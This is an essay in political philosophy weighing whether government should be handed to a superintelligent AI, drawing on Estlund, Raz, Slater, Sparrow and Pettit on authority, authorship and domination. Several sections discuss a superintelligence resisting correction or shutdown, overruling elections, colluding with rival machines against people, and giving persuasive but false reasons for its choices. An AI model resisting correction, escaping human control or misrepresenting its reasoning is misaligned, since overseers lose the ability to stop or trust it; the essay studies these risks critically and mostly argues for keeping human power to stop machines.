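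While a machine still only advises, people also have to decide how much weight to give its advice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI system's output should count as one reason among others and should not replace human judgement. People who follow this rule will sometimes overrule a machine that was right, but they will stay in practice at spotting its mistakes. Whenever events show who was right, they will also have better evidence about how far to trust the machine.

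Trusting a machine to some degree doesn't have to lead to a permanent handover of power. Someone who is 85% confident that a machine deserves trust could reasonably let it make many decisions but insist that people keep the power to stop it.

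## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

Even if people became almost certain that a machine was honest and made better collective decisions than any parliament, the argument for handing those decisions over would still depend on the claim that whoever makes a decision best should make it. Philosophers have disagreed about that claim since ancient Athens, though until recently they had human experts in mind.

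### Plato's navigator and Brennan's jury

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned to navigate, and they sneer at the one man who studies the stars. Plato concludes that philosophers should rule for much the same reason that the stargazer should steer. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) finds similar arguments in modern defences of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most.

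A navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers usually choose which port. If they paid to go to Corinth and the navigator took them to Syracuse because it was a finer city, they could fairly complain, however well he sailed. Plato thought his philosophers would also know which destination was best, and his argument fails without that assumption. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that machines will have the same kind of knowledge.

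According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan, author of *Against Democracy* (2016), argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. He compares voters to jurors. If jurors slept through a trial and convicted the defendant on a hunch, the defendant could object even if the hunch was right. Voters also impose decisions on people who can't opt out, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to a competent electorate.

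### "What makes you boss?"

The best-known reply comes from David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians lists three claims he finds in the case for epistocracy: some political questions have true answers, some citizens know those answers better than others, and their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third. For example, a dietitian may know what her brother-in-law should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet.

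Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from better judgement the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers the suggestion that economists should have extra votes because they understand policy better. He answers such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

A surgeon has authority to operate because the patient signed a consent form. But Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that most people have never consented to the government that rules them. He therefore proposes a different test, under which nobody has authority over another person without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. "Qualified" excludes Nazis and people with absurd beliefs, but it includes many people who are mistaken. A law that rests only on the Bible fails the test even if the Bible is right, because some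 reasonable people reject the Bible's authority.

Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be the boss of anyone else, not that experts should be. This avoids the fallacy, but it also supports rule by a superintelligence much less than it might seem to. Defendants have a right to a jury that is good enough, but they can't demand a new trial because a more capable jury was available. Likewise, a machine could be far better than the voters at setting a budget without the voters being incompetent to set one.

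Supporters of handover could answer that the standard should rise with the stakes, and that no human electorate is competent to manage weapons that could destroy civilisations. They may be right about some such decisions. But they would have to show this for each kind of decision, which would be much harder for hospital funding than for defence against an attack that lasts four seconds.

### Could everyone reasonable accept a machine?

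Estlund developed his test against John Stuart Mill's proposal that everyone should vote but educated people should have extra votes. In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan illustrates Estlund's objection with two candidates for president who seem identical except that one knows about international finance. This knowledge is useful, but a citizen might reasonably suspect that people who acquire it on Wall Street also tend to care less about social justice, and might prefer the other candidate. Educated voters may likewise share a hidden bias that cancels out the benefits of their education. Estlund doesn't have to prove that they do, because a reasonable suspicion is enough for Mill's scheme to fail the test.

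Mulligan answers that an objection fails if it would defeat every plausible form of government. Citizens can just as reasonably suspect that ordinary voters have harmful biases. Louisiana voters repeatedly elected politicians who supported racial segregation, and Mulligan suggests that the state's university professors might have passed more just laws. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy*, also argues that the objection's reasoning applies more widely than its supporters intend.

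Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI, partly because a machine belongs to no social class and has never worked on Wall Street. But people can reasonably suspect a machine of hidden biases too. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, notes that the world's digital archives favour some groups because those groups produced and preserved more of the record. He imagines a machine clever enough to read all the critics of this bias and correct for it, but citizens might still doubt that it had done so.

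Doubts about a machine's competence could fade. If a country's machine had prevented famines and epidemics for fifty years, while similar countries without one had suffered several, it might become unreasonable to deny that the machine was good at this. Estlund couldn't easily ignore such a record, because his own defence of democracy has what he calls an "epistemic element". He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to reach better decisions than other procedures that everyone qualified could accept. If everyone qualified could also accept rule by a machine, and the machine made better decisions than democracy, the same reasoning would favour the machine.

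Doubts about a machine's values would be harder to remove. Someone who gives priority to the worst off can lose a vote to people who care only about total welfare and still accept the result, because both sides had an equal say. She would have less reason to accept the ruling of a machine that had settled on total welfare, however good its forecasts were. The machine could instead give every moral view some weight, but people also disagree about how much weight each view should get.

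Mulligan could point out that some reasonable people reject majority rule as well. But people can accept an equal vote without agreeing that anyone else's values are better than their own, whereas to accept a machine that overrules the public on moral questions, they would have to agree that its values are better. This is a good reason to prefer voting while the machine's moral judgement is in dispute, though it would weaken if the dispute ended.

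### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, called the service conception, is much more favourable to a superintelligence. He thought that one person normally has authority over another if following the first's directions would help the second act better on reasons that already apply to them. People on a flood plain already have reason to leave before the water arrives. If they are more likely to leave in time by obeying the flood agency than by watching the river themselves, the agency has authority over them about when to leave.

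Raz also thought that an authority's directions should replace people's own judgement on the point at issue. Suppose someone who must choose between staying and leaving is right 70% of the time and the agency is right 95% of the time. If she obeys only when she agrees, she is following her own judgement and will be right 70% of the time. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to obey whenever they disagree, she will be right 82.5% of the time. To get the full benefit, she has to obey even when she thinks the agency is wrong. (She could do better still if she could tell which disagreements she was likely to win.)

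This test doesn't require an authority to be elected, or even human. It limits the authority of most real governments, because somebody usually knows more than they do about any given subject. Raz thought, for example, that an expert on drugs might not be bound by the government's judgement about which drugs are safe. If a superintelligence was better than everyone at everything, there would be no such experts, and its authority could extend to every subject and every citizen.

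Raz acknowledges in *The Problem of Authority* that many readers found his account implausible. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. Suppose an elected parliament and a brilliant dictator issue the same excellent tax law. Citizens would act on their reasons equally well by obeying either one, so the test gives both the same authority. *The Limits of Razian Authority* defends Raz against the charge that he set no limits on what an authority may decide, but finds the objection about expert dictators more powerful.

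Raz held that the service conception doesn't apply where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. A computer might choose someone's spouse better than they could, but most people would rather choose their own. Quezon's preference for a government run like hell by Filipinos applied the same idea to a nation.

Raz gave no scale for comparing the value of getting a decision right with the value of deciding for oneself, but one could work as follows. Suppose that getting a decision right is worth 10, and that people would get it right 70% of the time and a machine 95% of the time. The machine's advantage is worth 2.5, so people should decide for themselves if doing so is worth more than that to them. Even a perfect machine would have an advantage of only 3, unless it could also find better options. For a decision worth 1,000, the first machine's advantage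 would be 250. The machine's advantage is therefore greatest in large matters such as war, but a people may also care most about deciding those matters for itself.

*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if people who make a policy of obeying the expert don't run into problems much like the ones obedience was supposed to correct. This raises a practical difficulty, because a public that is bad at judging tax policy might also be bad at judging which machine to obey, or at noticing when that machine no longer deserved obedience. Obeying the flood agency mostly avoids this problem, since people can see whether a flood comes.

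### If the state is a service provider

In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), Scott Alexander distinguishes five versions of AI rule and argues that the state is a service provider and that people may automate services. This is persuasive about much of what governments do. A pensioner wants the right payment on the right day and does not particularly care whether a human clerk calculates it. If software can renew passports, inspect bridges and forecast floods better than officials can, sentimental attachment to officials is a poor reason to refuse it.

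But a customer decides which services to buy and can usually change supplier. The state decides what everyone must pay for and can imprison people who refuse. It also settles questions that are hard to describe as services, such as who counts as a citizen and when a doctor may help a patient die. Citizens are in some ways more like members of a housing co-operative than customers of a hotel. The members can hire a manager, or buy software to do the manager's job, and still decide for themselves whether to raise the rents, but letting software make the members' decisions too would be a much larger change.

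Alexander could answer that the members only hold meetings to get a well-run building. If the software can already identify what they want, the meeting wastes their time. Slater uses an example to test whether anything would be missing. An AI called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, studies the wishes of the whole population and proposes policies that nearly everyone agrees are better than politicians' policies. Politicians begin to copy its proposals. Eventually one politician departs from its advice, things go badly, and angry citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make policy automatically.

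Landru responds to public opinion faster than elections do and is assumed to govern well. Slater thinks it still lacks authorisation, which requires the public itself to approve important decisions. He compares it to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture the next day. If she had told the assistant to handle all such matters, he wouldn't have wronged her, but Slater thinks she might still feel that something was missing from her own part in the decision.

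Many employers would happily let an assistant choose all their furniture. The example is more convincing if the assistant chooses what the company makes or whom the employer marries. Slater's argument therefore applies most strongly to decisions that shape what kind of society people live in, and many other decisions could still be left to Landru.

### Authors of the law

Slater's reasoning depends on the idea that autonomy is authorship. Somebody else can arrange a good life for a person, but the person is its author only if it goes as it does because of their own decisions. Slater applies the same idea to a people, which governs itself only if its laws result from its own choices. Lechterman describes a similar argument that people ruled by a machine might feel alienated from a society they had no part in making, even if it served their interests.

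Each citizen plays only a very small part in writing the laws. One vote among fifty million almost never changes a result, and people who vote against a law are hardly its authors. Estlund compares the hope that democracy could spare people from being ruled against their will to the Holy Grail, and thinks it is "safely hidden". So the claim that citizens write their own laws can't mean that each citizen gets the laws they chose.

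It makes more sense as a claim about the group, whose laws change when enough citizens change their minds. In his 1955 story "Franchise", Asimov imagined a society where even this no longer happens. As Revel and Pénigaud recount it, a supercomputer picks one "voter of the year", interviews that person briefly and then announces who will run the country. The result might match what an election would have produced, but citizens who held a long public argument could only hope that the computer's calculation reflected it.

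Donahue defends group authorship by objecting to every form of epistocracy. He argues that a people needs the chance to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together, and that rule by experts or machines denies it that chance. If a machine had abolished slavery, no nation could take credit for it. But enslaved people would surely have preferred being freed by a machine in 1750 to being freed by their fellow citizens a century later. Moral achievement may be a good reason to leave some decisions to the public, but it is a weak one when victims would have to wait longer for relief.

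Lechterman thinks it is unclear how much weight people should give to avoiding alienation, and that many would accept alienation in exchange for a large reduction in injustice. That seems right. The authorship argument supports public control most strongly where the public's mistakes would be tolerable and the choice would reveal a lot about what kind of country it is.

### Reasons that people can assess

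Landru's citizens might also want to know why it had closed their hospital. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, identifies two ways in which AI can be too opaque for legitimate authority. People may be unable to find out which facts about their case produced a decision, or what general rules lie behind all such decisions. Publishing the principles on which a company trained its model helps with the general rules, but it does little for a woman who wants to know why the machine refused her disability benefit.

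Abiri also argues that AI lacks roots in any political community. A local judge shares the norms and experience of the people in court, whereas a model works from statistical patterns. Abiri proposes that the public help write the principles developers use to train their models. However, a people can adopt rules written elsewhere, and a foreign expert who moves to a country may come to understand it well. A community may need a way to argue with its rulers more than it needs rulers with local roots.

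Slater holds that citizens can authorise a policy only if they can learn what it is and why someone prefers it to the alternatives. He thinks it would be enough for some people to follow the machine's reasoning and explain it to the rest, much as economists explain interest rates now. This is a sensible standard, and a superintelligence might meet it better than human ministers do, since ministers often hide their reasons or misunderstand them. But the machine would have to give its actual reasons, and a very persuasive machine could easily write a plausible justification for a policy it had chosen on other grounds.

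The public seems to want explanations of this sort. *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* (Hale, 2026) describes a report which found that people want more insight into how their governments use AI.

### How often must people say yes?

A referendum could authorise a machine to rule, but people would go on living under it long after the vote. Slater considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep its AI ruler, Landru. He accepts that if such votes were enough, rule by AI would be acceptable. He doesn't say how often people should vote, but argues that they must have a regular say because a people can be autonomous only over a long period.

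Fifty years between votes is clearly too long. A citizen who was seventeen at one vote would be sixty-seven at the next, after spending her whole working life under a government she had never had a chance to reject. A vote every five years would avoid this, provided the country could still govern itself if the machine lost. If it couldn't, voters would have to choose between the machine and chaos, and the machine would win every time whether or not they liked it.

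Regular votes would also help correct mistakes about values. Citizens may not know in advance whether they will accept how a machine weighs hospitals against fuel prices, but they can find out by living with the results for a few years. A machine that kept winning competitive elections after citizens had lived with its decisions would have a serious claim to legitimacy.

### Representatives made of software

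Defenders of handover answer that people already let elected representatives decide for them, and nobody calls this disenfranchisement.

Estlund thinks epistocracy permanently subjects some people to the rule of certain others, whereas under majority rule people who lose one vote can win the next. Landa and Pevnick (2019) expose a weakness in this argument. They object that even if it is a good defence of direct democracy, it doesn't work for representative democracy, where members of parliament hold powers that other citizens don't. If that is acceptable, giving someone special powers to decide can't be wrong in itself.

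Rule by elected representatives is acceptable mostly because citizens can vote them out, stand against them, and expect them to obey the laws they pass. Citizens could also vote out a machine that served short, renewable terms, and could perhaps run rival machines against it. They could do neither if they handed over power permanently.

Lechterman describes several proposals to replace politicians with software. In 2018 a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, for a similar purpose. He doubts that such chatbots could do the job, since a politician has to negotiate, manage staff and meet people with competing interests. This objection is weaker now that agents can do far more than those chatbots. Lechterman allowed that a more advanced agent might do the work better than most humans.

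The physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's views, to negotiate laws with everyone else's. This would represent people in much more detail than a vote for one party. Lechterman worries that it would favour citizens with the time and education to train their bots well, and that it leaves out public debate, in which people sometimes discover that their first opinion was wrong.

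The writer Jamie Susskind has imagined a "data democracy" that would learn what people want from their travel, purchases, searches and metabolic rates. But people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they value. For example, someone who stays up late reading celebrity gossip may not want the government's decisions to reflect that habit.

Finally, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything and rules by its own judgement about justice, using citizens' preferences only when it thinks they matter. Unlike the bots, it wouldn't represent anyone. The comparison with elected politicians fits Hidalgo's proposal reasonably well but hardly fits the algocrat. Bentham's Bulldog, however, wants something closer to the algocrat.

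### What the polls measure

The idea of replacing politicians has had considerable support. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in Spain, conducted before modern chatbots were available to the public:

| Respondents in 2021 | Supported replacing at least some politicians with AI |
|---|---|
| China | more than 75% |
| Europe | 51% |
| United States | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 31% |

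In polls from autumn 2026, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*), and half of the voters surveyed said that AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public, but cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it.

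These results don't show that people have changed their minds since 2021. Someone can want fewer politicians and still not want a company to build a superintelligence. Replacing "some politicians" is also much less drastic than giving a machine the final say. A poll measures whether people think a machine should rule, and they could be wrong either way. Even 75% support in a survey doesn't authorise a machine to rule, because the respondents didn't have to live with their answers.

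### If democracy matters only for its results

Some philosophers value democracy only because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and make people richer. Lechterman argues that anyone who consistently holds this view must accept that a machine which reliably did these things better would have a claim to rule. On this view, once engineers had solved the problems of bias, hacking and manipulation, people would be morally obliged to hand over power.

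Bentham's Bulldog finds this view of democracy plausible and offers two comparisons. Countries don't let children vote, and few people think this wrongs them. No one would insist on consulting people who know nothing about cancer before deciding which cancer treatments to develop, yet most voters know little about the issues they vote on.

Children, however, are excluded from voting only until they grow up, so the exclusion doesn't divide people into permanent rulers and subjects. A permanent machine government would exclude adults from power for life. The cancer example shows that experts should make many technical decisions, but voters can still replace the government that funds the research and decides how much to spend on it.

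People who care only about results also have a reason to keep elections, because one of democracy's most useful results is that a country can remove a bad government without a civil war. The power to dismiss a machine would give the same kind of protection if the machine began to govern badly.

Others value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, whereas rule by a king or a wealthy elite ranks some people above others. Lechterman thinks a machine ruler might avoid this problem, because it wouldn't live among people or expect them to bow to it, and every human would be equally subject to it. He has a point, but only if no human has special influence over the machine. If a few engineers could adjust its values, they would rank above everyone else.

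### Votes for digital minds

The most unusual reply is that human control would disenfranchise far more beings than machine rule would. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future minds to be digital and cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that they could outnumber humans a quadrillion to one, but warns readers not to take the number literally. If those minds can think and suffer, a government that answered only to humans would exclude almost everyone. Giving them political rights would continue the liberal tradition of extending the vote, and because they would be so numerous, they would make nearly all the decisions.

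If such minds ever exist and have interests of their own, their points of view could be as qualified as anyone's, so Estlund's test would count against a government that they had good reason to reject. A rule that humans must always decide simply because they are human would be hard to defend.

But the argument supports giving digital minds votes, which is different from letting the wisest machines rule. If a few superintelligences made every major decision, a quadrillion ordinary digital minds would have no more say than humans. The size of that population therefore can't justify a handover that excludes most of it from power.

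Equal votes would also be hard to maintain if voters could be copied. Suppose that 50 million people vote in a country, and that a company starts running 60 million copies of a program that the law treats as a citizen. The copies would immediately have a majority. If the company had chosen the program for its political opinions, it would have decided the election. Any fair system would need rules about who may create new voters and how many, and someone would have to make those rules before the new voters arrived.

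Bentham's Bulldog claims that, in a world with very many digital minds, the only way to prevent handoff is to disenfranchise them. But a country could let digital minds vote and require separate majorities of humans and digital minds. Switzerland has a similar rule for amending its constitution, which takes a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, so the large cantons can't simply outvote the small ones. A country could also protect digital minds from cruelty by law, as many countries protect animals, before deciding whether to give them votes.

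A reader at Forethought doubted that people would notice much difference between rule by a single AI and an electorate in which 99% of voters were machines. The reader also thought that most people already have almost no political power and could live more freely under a benevolent emperor than they do today. Someone who has never felt that voting mattered may not mind losing the vote if government improves.

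Bentham's Bulldog also offers the reassurance that if it is wrong to take decisions away from people, machines that reason better about morality than people do will realise this and leave people to make their own choices. Perhaps they would, but then a wise machine would also have a good reason to refuse a permanent handover. If it accepted one and let people go on voting, the elections would last only as long as it approved of them. Political philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does.

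## Whether people can be free under a kind master

People who object to rule by even kind machines often compare the subjects to pets. The best-known version comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, describes his fear that a computer running a country's economy or nuclear defences might come to rate its own efficiency above its ethical duties. Minsky reportedly said that people might never regain control from such machines, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

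A magazine attributed the remark about pets to Minsky in 1970, but he may not have said it. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, gives several reasons to distrust the article. Its writer, Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about. He described the robot rolling from room to room, although Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said that nobody had ever demonstrated it for him. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and later said that Darrach had made up another quotation, which predicted a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years. Muehlhauser was still asking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016, so it is unclear whether Minsky also denied the line about pets. American Heritage (2001) quotes him as saying in 1967 that within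 ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", but gives no source.

In March 2015 Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that if a superintelligence began rapidly improving itself, people would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky" (StarTalk transcript, *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*; Motherboard, *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*). Tyson suggested that the machines would get rid of violent humans and breed the docile ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was more cheerful. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes him as saying that people want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time.

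Musk added that the machine's objective would be enormously important. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this misses the main problem. He argues that people who need luck to be treated well are already unfree, even if they are lucky. He published this argument in 2023 and repeated it in a talk, *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Sparrow, 2024).

### Freedom without a doorkeeper

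Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts its explanation of domination with a single choice. In its example, a woman can become a nurse, a pilot or a potter. If her father locks her in on the morning of the pilots' exam, he interferes with her choice. If he could lock her in whenever he liked, and nobody could stop him or make him answer for it, he dominates her even if he never does.

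*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's point that freedom requires both open doors and the absence of any "doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity. Philosophers call this republican freedom, after the Roman republic, where a free person was someone without a master.

The standard example is a slave whose kind owner never beats him and rarely gives him orders. The slave still watches the owner's moods and adjusts what he says and does, because the kindness could end at any time. Hamilton gives a similar example of someone who heaps praise on a bad-tempered spouse to keep the peace.

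Interference isn't always domination. If an alcoholic asks a friend to lock up her drink and can ask for the key back, she is still in charge. Republicans think of good laws similarly. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but they can remain free if they have effective ways to challenge and change it.

### Why kindness is not enough

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument as a series of premises, which come to this:

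1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. A superintelligence would dominate people even if it was friendly.
4. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third claim is the most controversial. Sparrow defends it by comparing a friendly machine to a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator even if he interferes only for people's own good. A friendlier machine might first ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow answers that citizens are free under a government only if they can also check its power when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Most people who write about superintelligence assume it could defeat any such attempt. If they are right, people would keep their freedoms only as long as the machine allowed.

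This argument applies even without a handover. A superintelligence that officially only gave advice would still be a master if it could seize the budget whenever it liked. People who refused to let it govern would be like the slave whose owner rarely gives orders. So the argument also counts against some arrangements that most critics of handover would accept.

How much a machine dominated people would also depend on which of their choices it could interfere with. Pettit assumes that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of how it affects the group's members. A machine might be able to decide where humanity sends its spacecraft but have no power over anyone's job, home or opinions. Humanity would then have lost a good deal of collective agency, yet the machine would hardly dominate anyone. People who object to such a machine need a different objection from Sparrow's.

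### A machine that cannot want to interfere

Sparrow accepts that people could stay free alongside a superintelligence that could not act against their interests, such as one incapable of wanting to harm them. But he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. He also doubts that a machine with these limits would count as an agent, and therefore as truly intelligent.

The doubt about agency is weak. As Luck points out, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents.

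If the machine had no will, it might not be able to dominate anyone. Republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate or be dominated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A blizzard can keep a family indoors for a week without dominating them. Hamilton describes how Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram use this idea to defend government by algorithm. They argue that an algorithm has no will to impose, leaves officials less discretion and is never hungry or proud, so it could dominate people less than human rulers do. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise, the algorithm may pass on the will of its makers.

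That is a good defence of software that calculates pensions by a published formula. It works less well for a superintelligence that sets budgets, because no formula settles what a budget should contain. The machine would have to choose among many defensible budgets and plan how to carry one out. If choosing and planning don't amount to having a will, the masters are the people who shaped the machine's choices, because they do have one.

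A machine that governs also can't avoid interfering, since it has to tax people and enforce laws. Engineers could at most promise that it would never want to interfere against people's interests, and someone has to decide what those interests are. If the machine decides, it imposes its own view of what is good for people, which Pettit counts as domination even when the motive is kind. If engineers decide permanently, their view is locked in. If the public decides and can change its mind, the machine is not a master, but that is because the public controls it. Making the machine incapable of malice would remove a terrible danger, but it would not put people in control.

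### Who would enforce the limits?

When an institution has too much power, republican theorists usually recommend reforming it, for example with tighter rules, new officials or a court of appeal. Rost argues that such reforms have nothing to fix when the domination comes from the gap in ability between the machine and the people it governs. A constitution could give legislators the right to overrule a superintelligence, but they could revoke its power only if they could enforce that right against a more capable opponent.

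Rost considers several reasons why a superintelligence might accept correction or shutdown. Its makers might have made it value accepting correction, or it might conclude that keeping people's trust helps it govern. In both cases people could correct the machine only because it approved of being corrected, so they would still depend on a kind master. Or its design might make resistance impossible, or it might be too weak to resist. Either of these would make people free of it. But nobody has shown how to design a superintelligence that cannot resist, and a machine too weak to resist is weaker than the one most people in this debate have in mind.

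Citizens of a strong state have some protection from its ruler, even though no crowd can defeat a modern army, because the ruler depends on soldiers, clerks and electricians, and enough of them may refuse to obey. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled Bucharest in December 1989, on the day the army changed sides. A superintelligence with its own drones, software and repair robots would not need anybody's obedience. This large difference between a strong state and a machine would grow with every job that people automated.

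Several rival machines might restrain one another. Rost thinks this could help with the danger that everything depends on one machine, but still regards domination by a far more capable agent as a problem that existing political theory can't solve. Suppose strength can be added up, and two machines have 50 units each while people have 5. If the machines quarrel, whichever one people support will win, so both have a reason to treat people well. If one machine grows to 60 while the other shrinks to 40, people's support no longer changes the result. And if the machines make a deal, people have 5 units against their combined 100. Poland's powerful neighbours, Russia, Prussia and Austria, were rivals, yet between 1772 and 1795 they divided the whole country among themselves.

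People would be safer if they kept control of something the machines needed, such as the electricity supply, but using that control might be ruinous. In Darrach's article, Minsky compares switching off a computer that defends a country or runs its economy to "cutting off its food supply". The threat of a shutdown is not a very reliable check if carrying it out would hurt people at least as much as the machine.

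### If freedom means being left alone

Many people have a simpler idea of freedom, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. On this view, people are free to the extent that others don't prevent them from doing what they otherwise could. This seems to imply that a slave with a sufficiently kind owner is free, which is hard to believe.

Defenders of the view that freedom is only the absence of interference, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, can explain why the slave of a kind master is much less free than he looks. He can go to the market, and he can insult his master, but he probably can't insult his master and then go to the market. The master's power rules out many combinations of actions like this one.

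A superintelligence might close off very few options. If nobody could flatter or offend it, citizens could insult it and still collect their pensions. On this view, the loss of freedom would depend mainly on how likely the machine was to interfere. If it had a 1% chance each year of turning against people, the chance over fifty years would be about 40%, and anyone planning a life would have reason to worry. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the chance over fifty years would be about one in 20,000, and most people could forget about it, though Sparrow would still call that machine a master.

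The two accounts of freedom therefore disagree most about the safest machines. If the risk of harm were one in a million, it is hard to see what people would lose in daily life, and a republican who calls them slaves is stretching the word. But nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence is that safe. Until someone can, even people who only want to be left alone have good reason to keep the power to stop it.

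### God, parents and surgeons

Luck replies to Sparrow by comparing a friendly superintelligence to God, whom many philosophers conceive of as all-powerful, perfectly good and impossible to overthrow. If a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, so would God, and people who value their freedom should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks that anyone who wants God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

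Some people would happily accept that living under God would make us unfree too. The journalist Christopher Hitchens used to compare it to living in a celestial North Korea. Believers can point out that God is good by definition, whereas a company's machine is good only if its engineers succeeded. Still, the comparison between God and the machine shows that many people object much less to a power they can't control if they are sure it is good.

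Luck uses a story to argue against the premise that people should want to be completely free. Humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, grows rich and decadent, and decides to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one version, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against them, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though the machine dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have under a ruler that interferes only when interfering is right.

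The story shows that preventing a massacre can matter more than human freedom. But it assumes that the machine is right. People living under such a machine might be unable to tell whether it had stopped a massacre or wrongly stopped a legitimate act of self-defence, and they would be unable to overrule it in either case. Luck is not confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

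Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because nobody could remove that power without destroying the intimacy and care that children need. She wants families to have as little domination as is compatible with this. Surgeons also have great power over patients under anaesthetic. But children grow up, courts can take them away from cruel parents, and patients can refuse an operation beforehand or sue afterwards. In both cases somebody stronger than the master can step in. Nobody would be stronger than a superintelligence, and people would never outgrow it. (Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children, only that domination is sometimes acceptable.)

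Pettit once wrote that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of government he recommends. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit might be more sympathetic to machine rulers than Sparrow is. Luck may be right, but Pettit recommends a government whose decisions citizens can contest. An incorruptible machine might make an excellent official in such a government without being a ruler that nobody could remove.

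### Should the research stop?

Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it. Luck explains the reasoning by comparing it to deciding whether to fly. People board planes because the best outcome is that they arrive safely. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds.

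People might accept a kind machine as their master if the alternative were bad enough. Hundreds of millions of people already live under rulers they can't remove, and many of those rulers are cruel. A kind machine would be much better than a cruel ruler, but its subjects would have to give up the hope that their grandchildren might live without a master. Sparrow grants that people might sometimes be right to accept life as a machine's pets, but he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat, not a benefit of the technology.

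Sparrow's premises also support a narrower conclusion than ending AI research. They count against machines that people could not stop, which do not include software that reads X-rays. Sparrow could reply that research on harmless systems may lead to dangerous ones, and that nobody can say in advance where the line between them falls. This is a serious worry, but it is a forecast about technology that the theory of freedom does not support.

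### How people would differ from Labradors

People ruled by a superintelligence could resemble a pet dog in three ways. They might depend on the machine for almost everything, as a dog depends on its owner for food. They might be unable to follow the reasons for some of its decisions, just as no explanation could make a dog understand why it is at the vet's. And they might have no other country to emigrate to, just as a dog that runs away is still in a world that people run.

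But owners buy and sell dogs, and breeders have selected them over many generations for tameness. Nobody has bred people to enjoy obedience, so a life that suits a dog might make a person miserable. People can also argue with their keeper and remember what they have lost. Most importantly, people, unlike dogs, would be making their own master, so they can still decide what a superintelligence will be like or whether to build one.

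Mountain gorillas may be a closer comparison than pets. Nobody bred them, and they live by their own habits in national parks. There are only about a thousand of them, but their numbers have grown because rangers protect them, and their survival depends on governments they don't know about.

The difference in breeding might not last, either. Dogs are descended from wolves, which had no owners. A machine could make people more docile without the breeding programme that Tyson imagined. If it ran the schools and advised every parent for several generations, people might come to want mainly what it was good at providing. They could then be happy, but their happiness would be very poor evidence that they were free.

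## What people would lose in agency and purpose

People could be happy under a machine government and still have lost something they valued more than happiness. The argument for handover therefore depends on its fourth claim, that no loss from giving up decisions outweighs the gain.

A violin teacher living under a wise machine government could raise two sons, go to church and spend her evenings writing a novel. She would have about as much individual agency as anyone today. But she would have no share in collective agency, because no human would help decide whether the country goes to war or whether humanity settles other planets.

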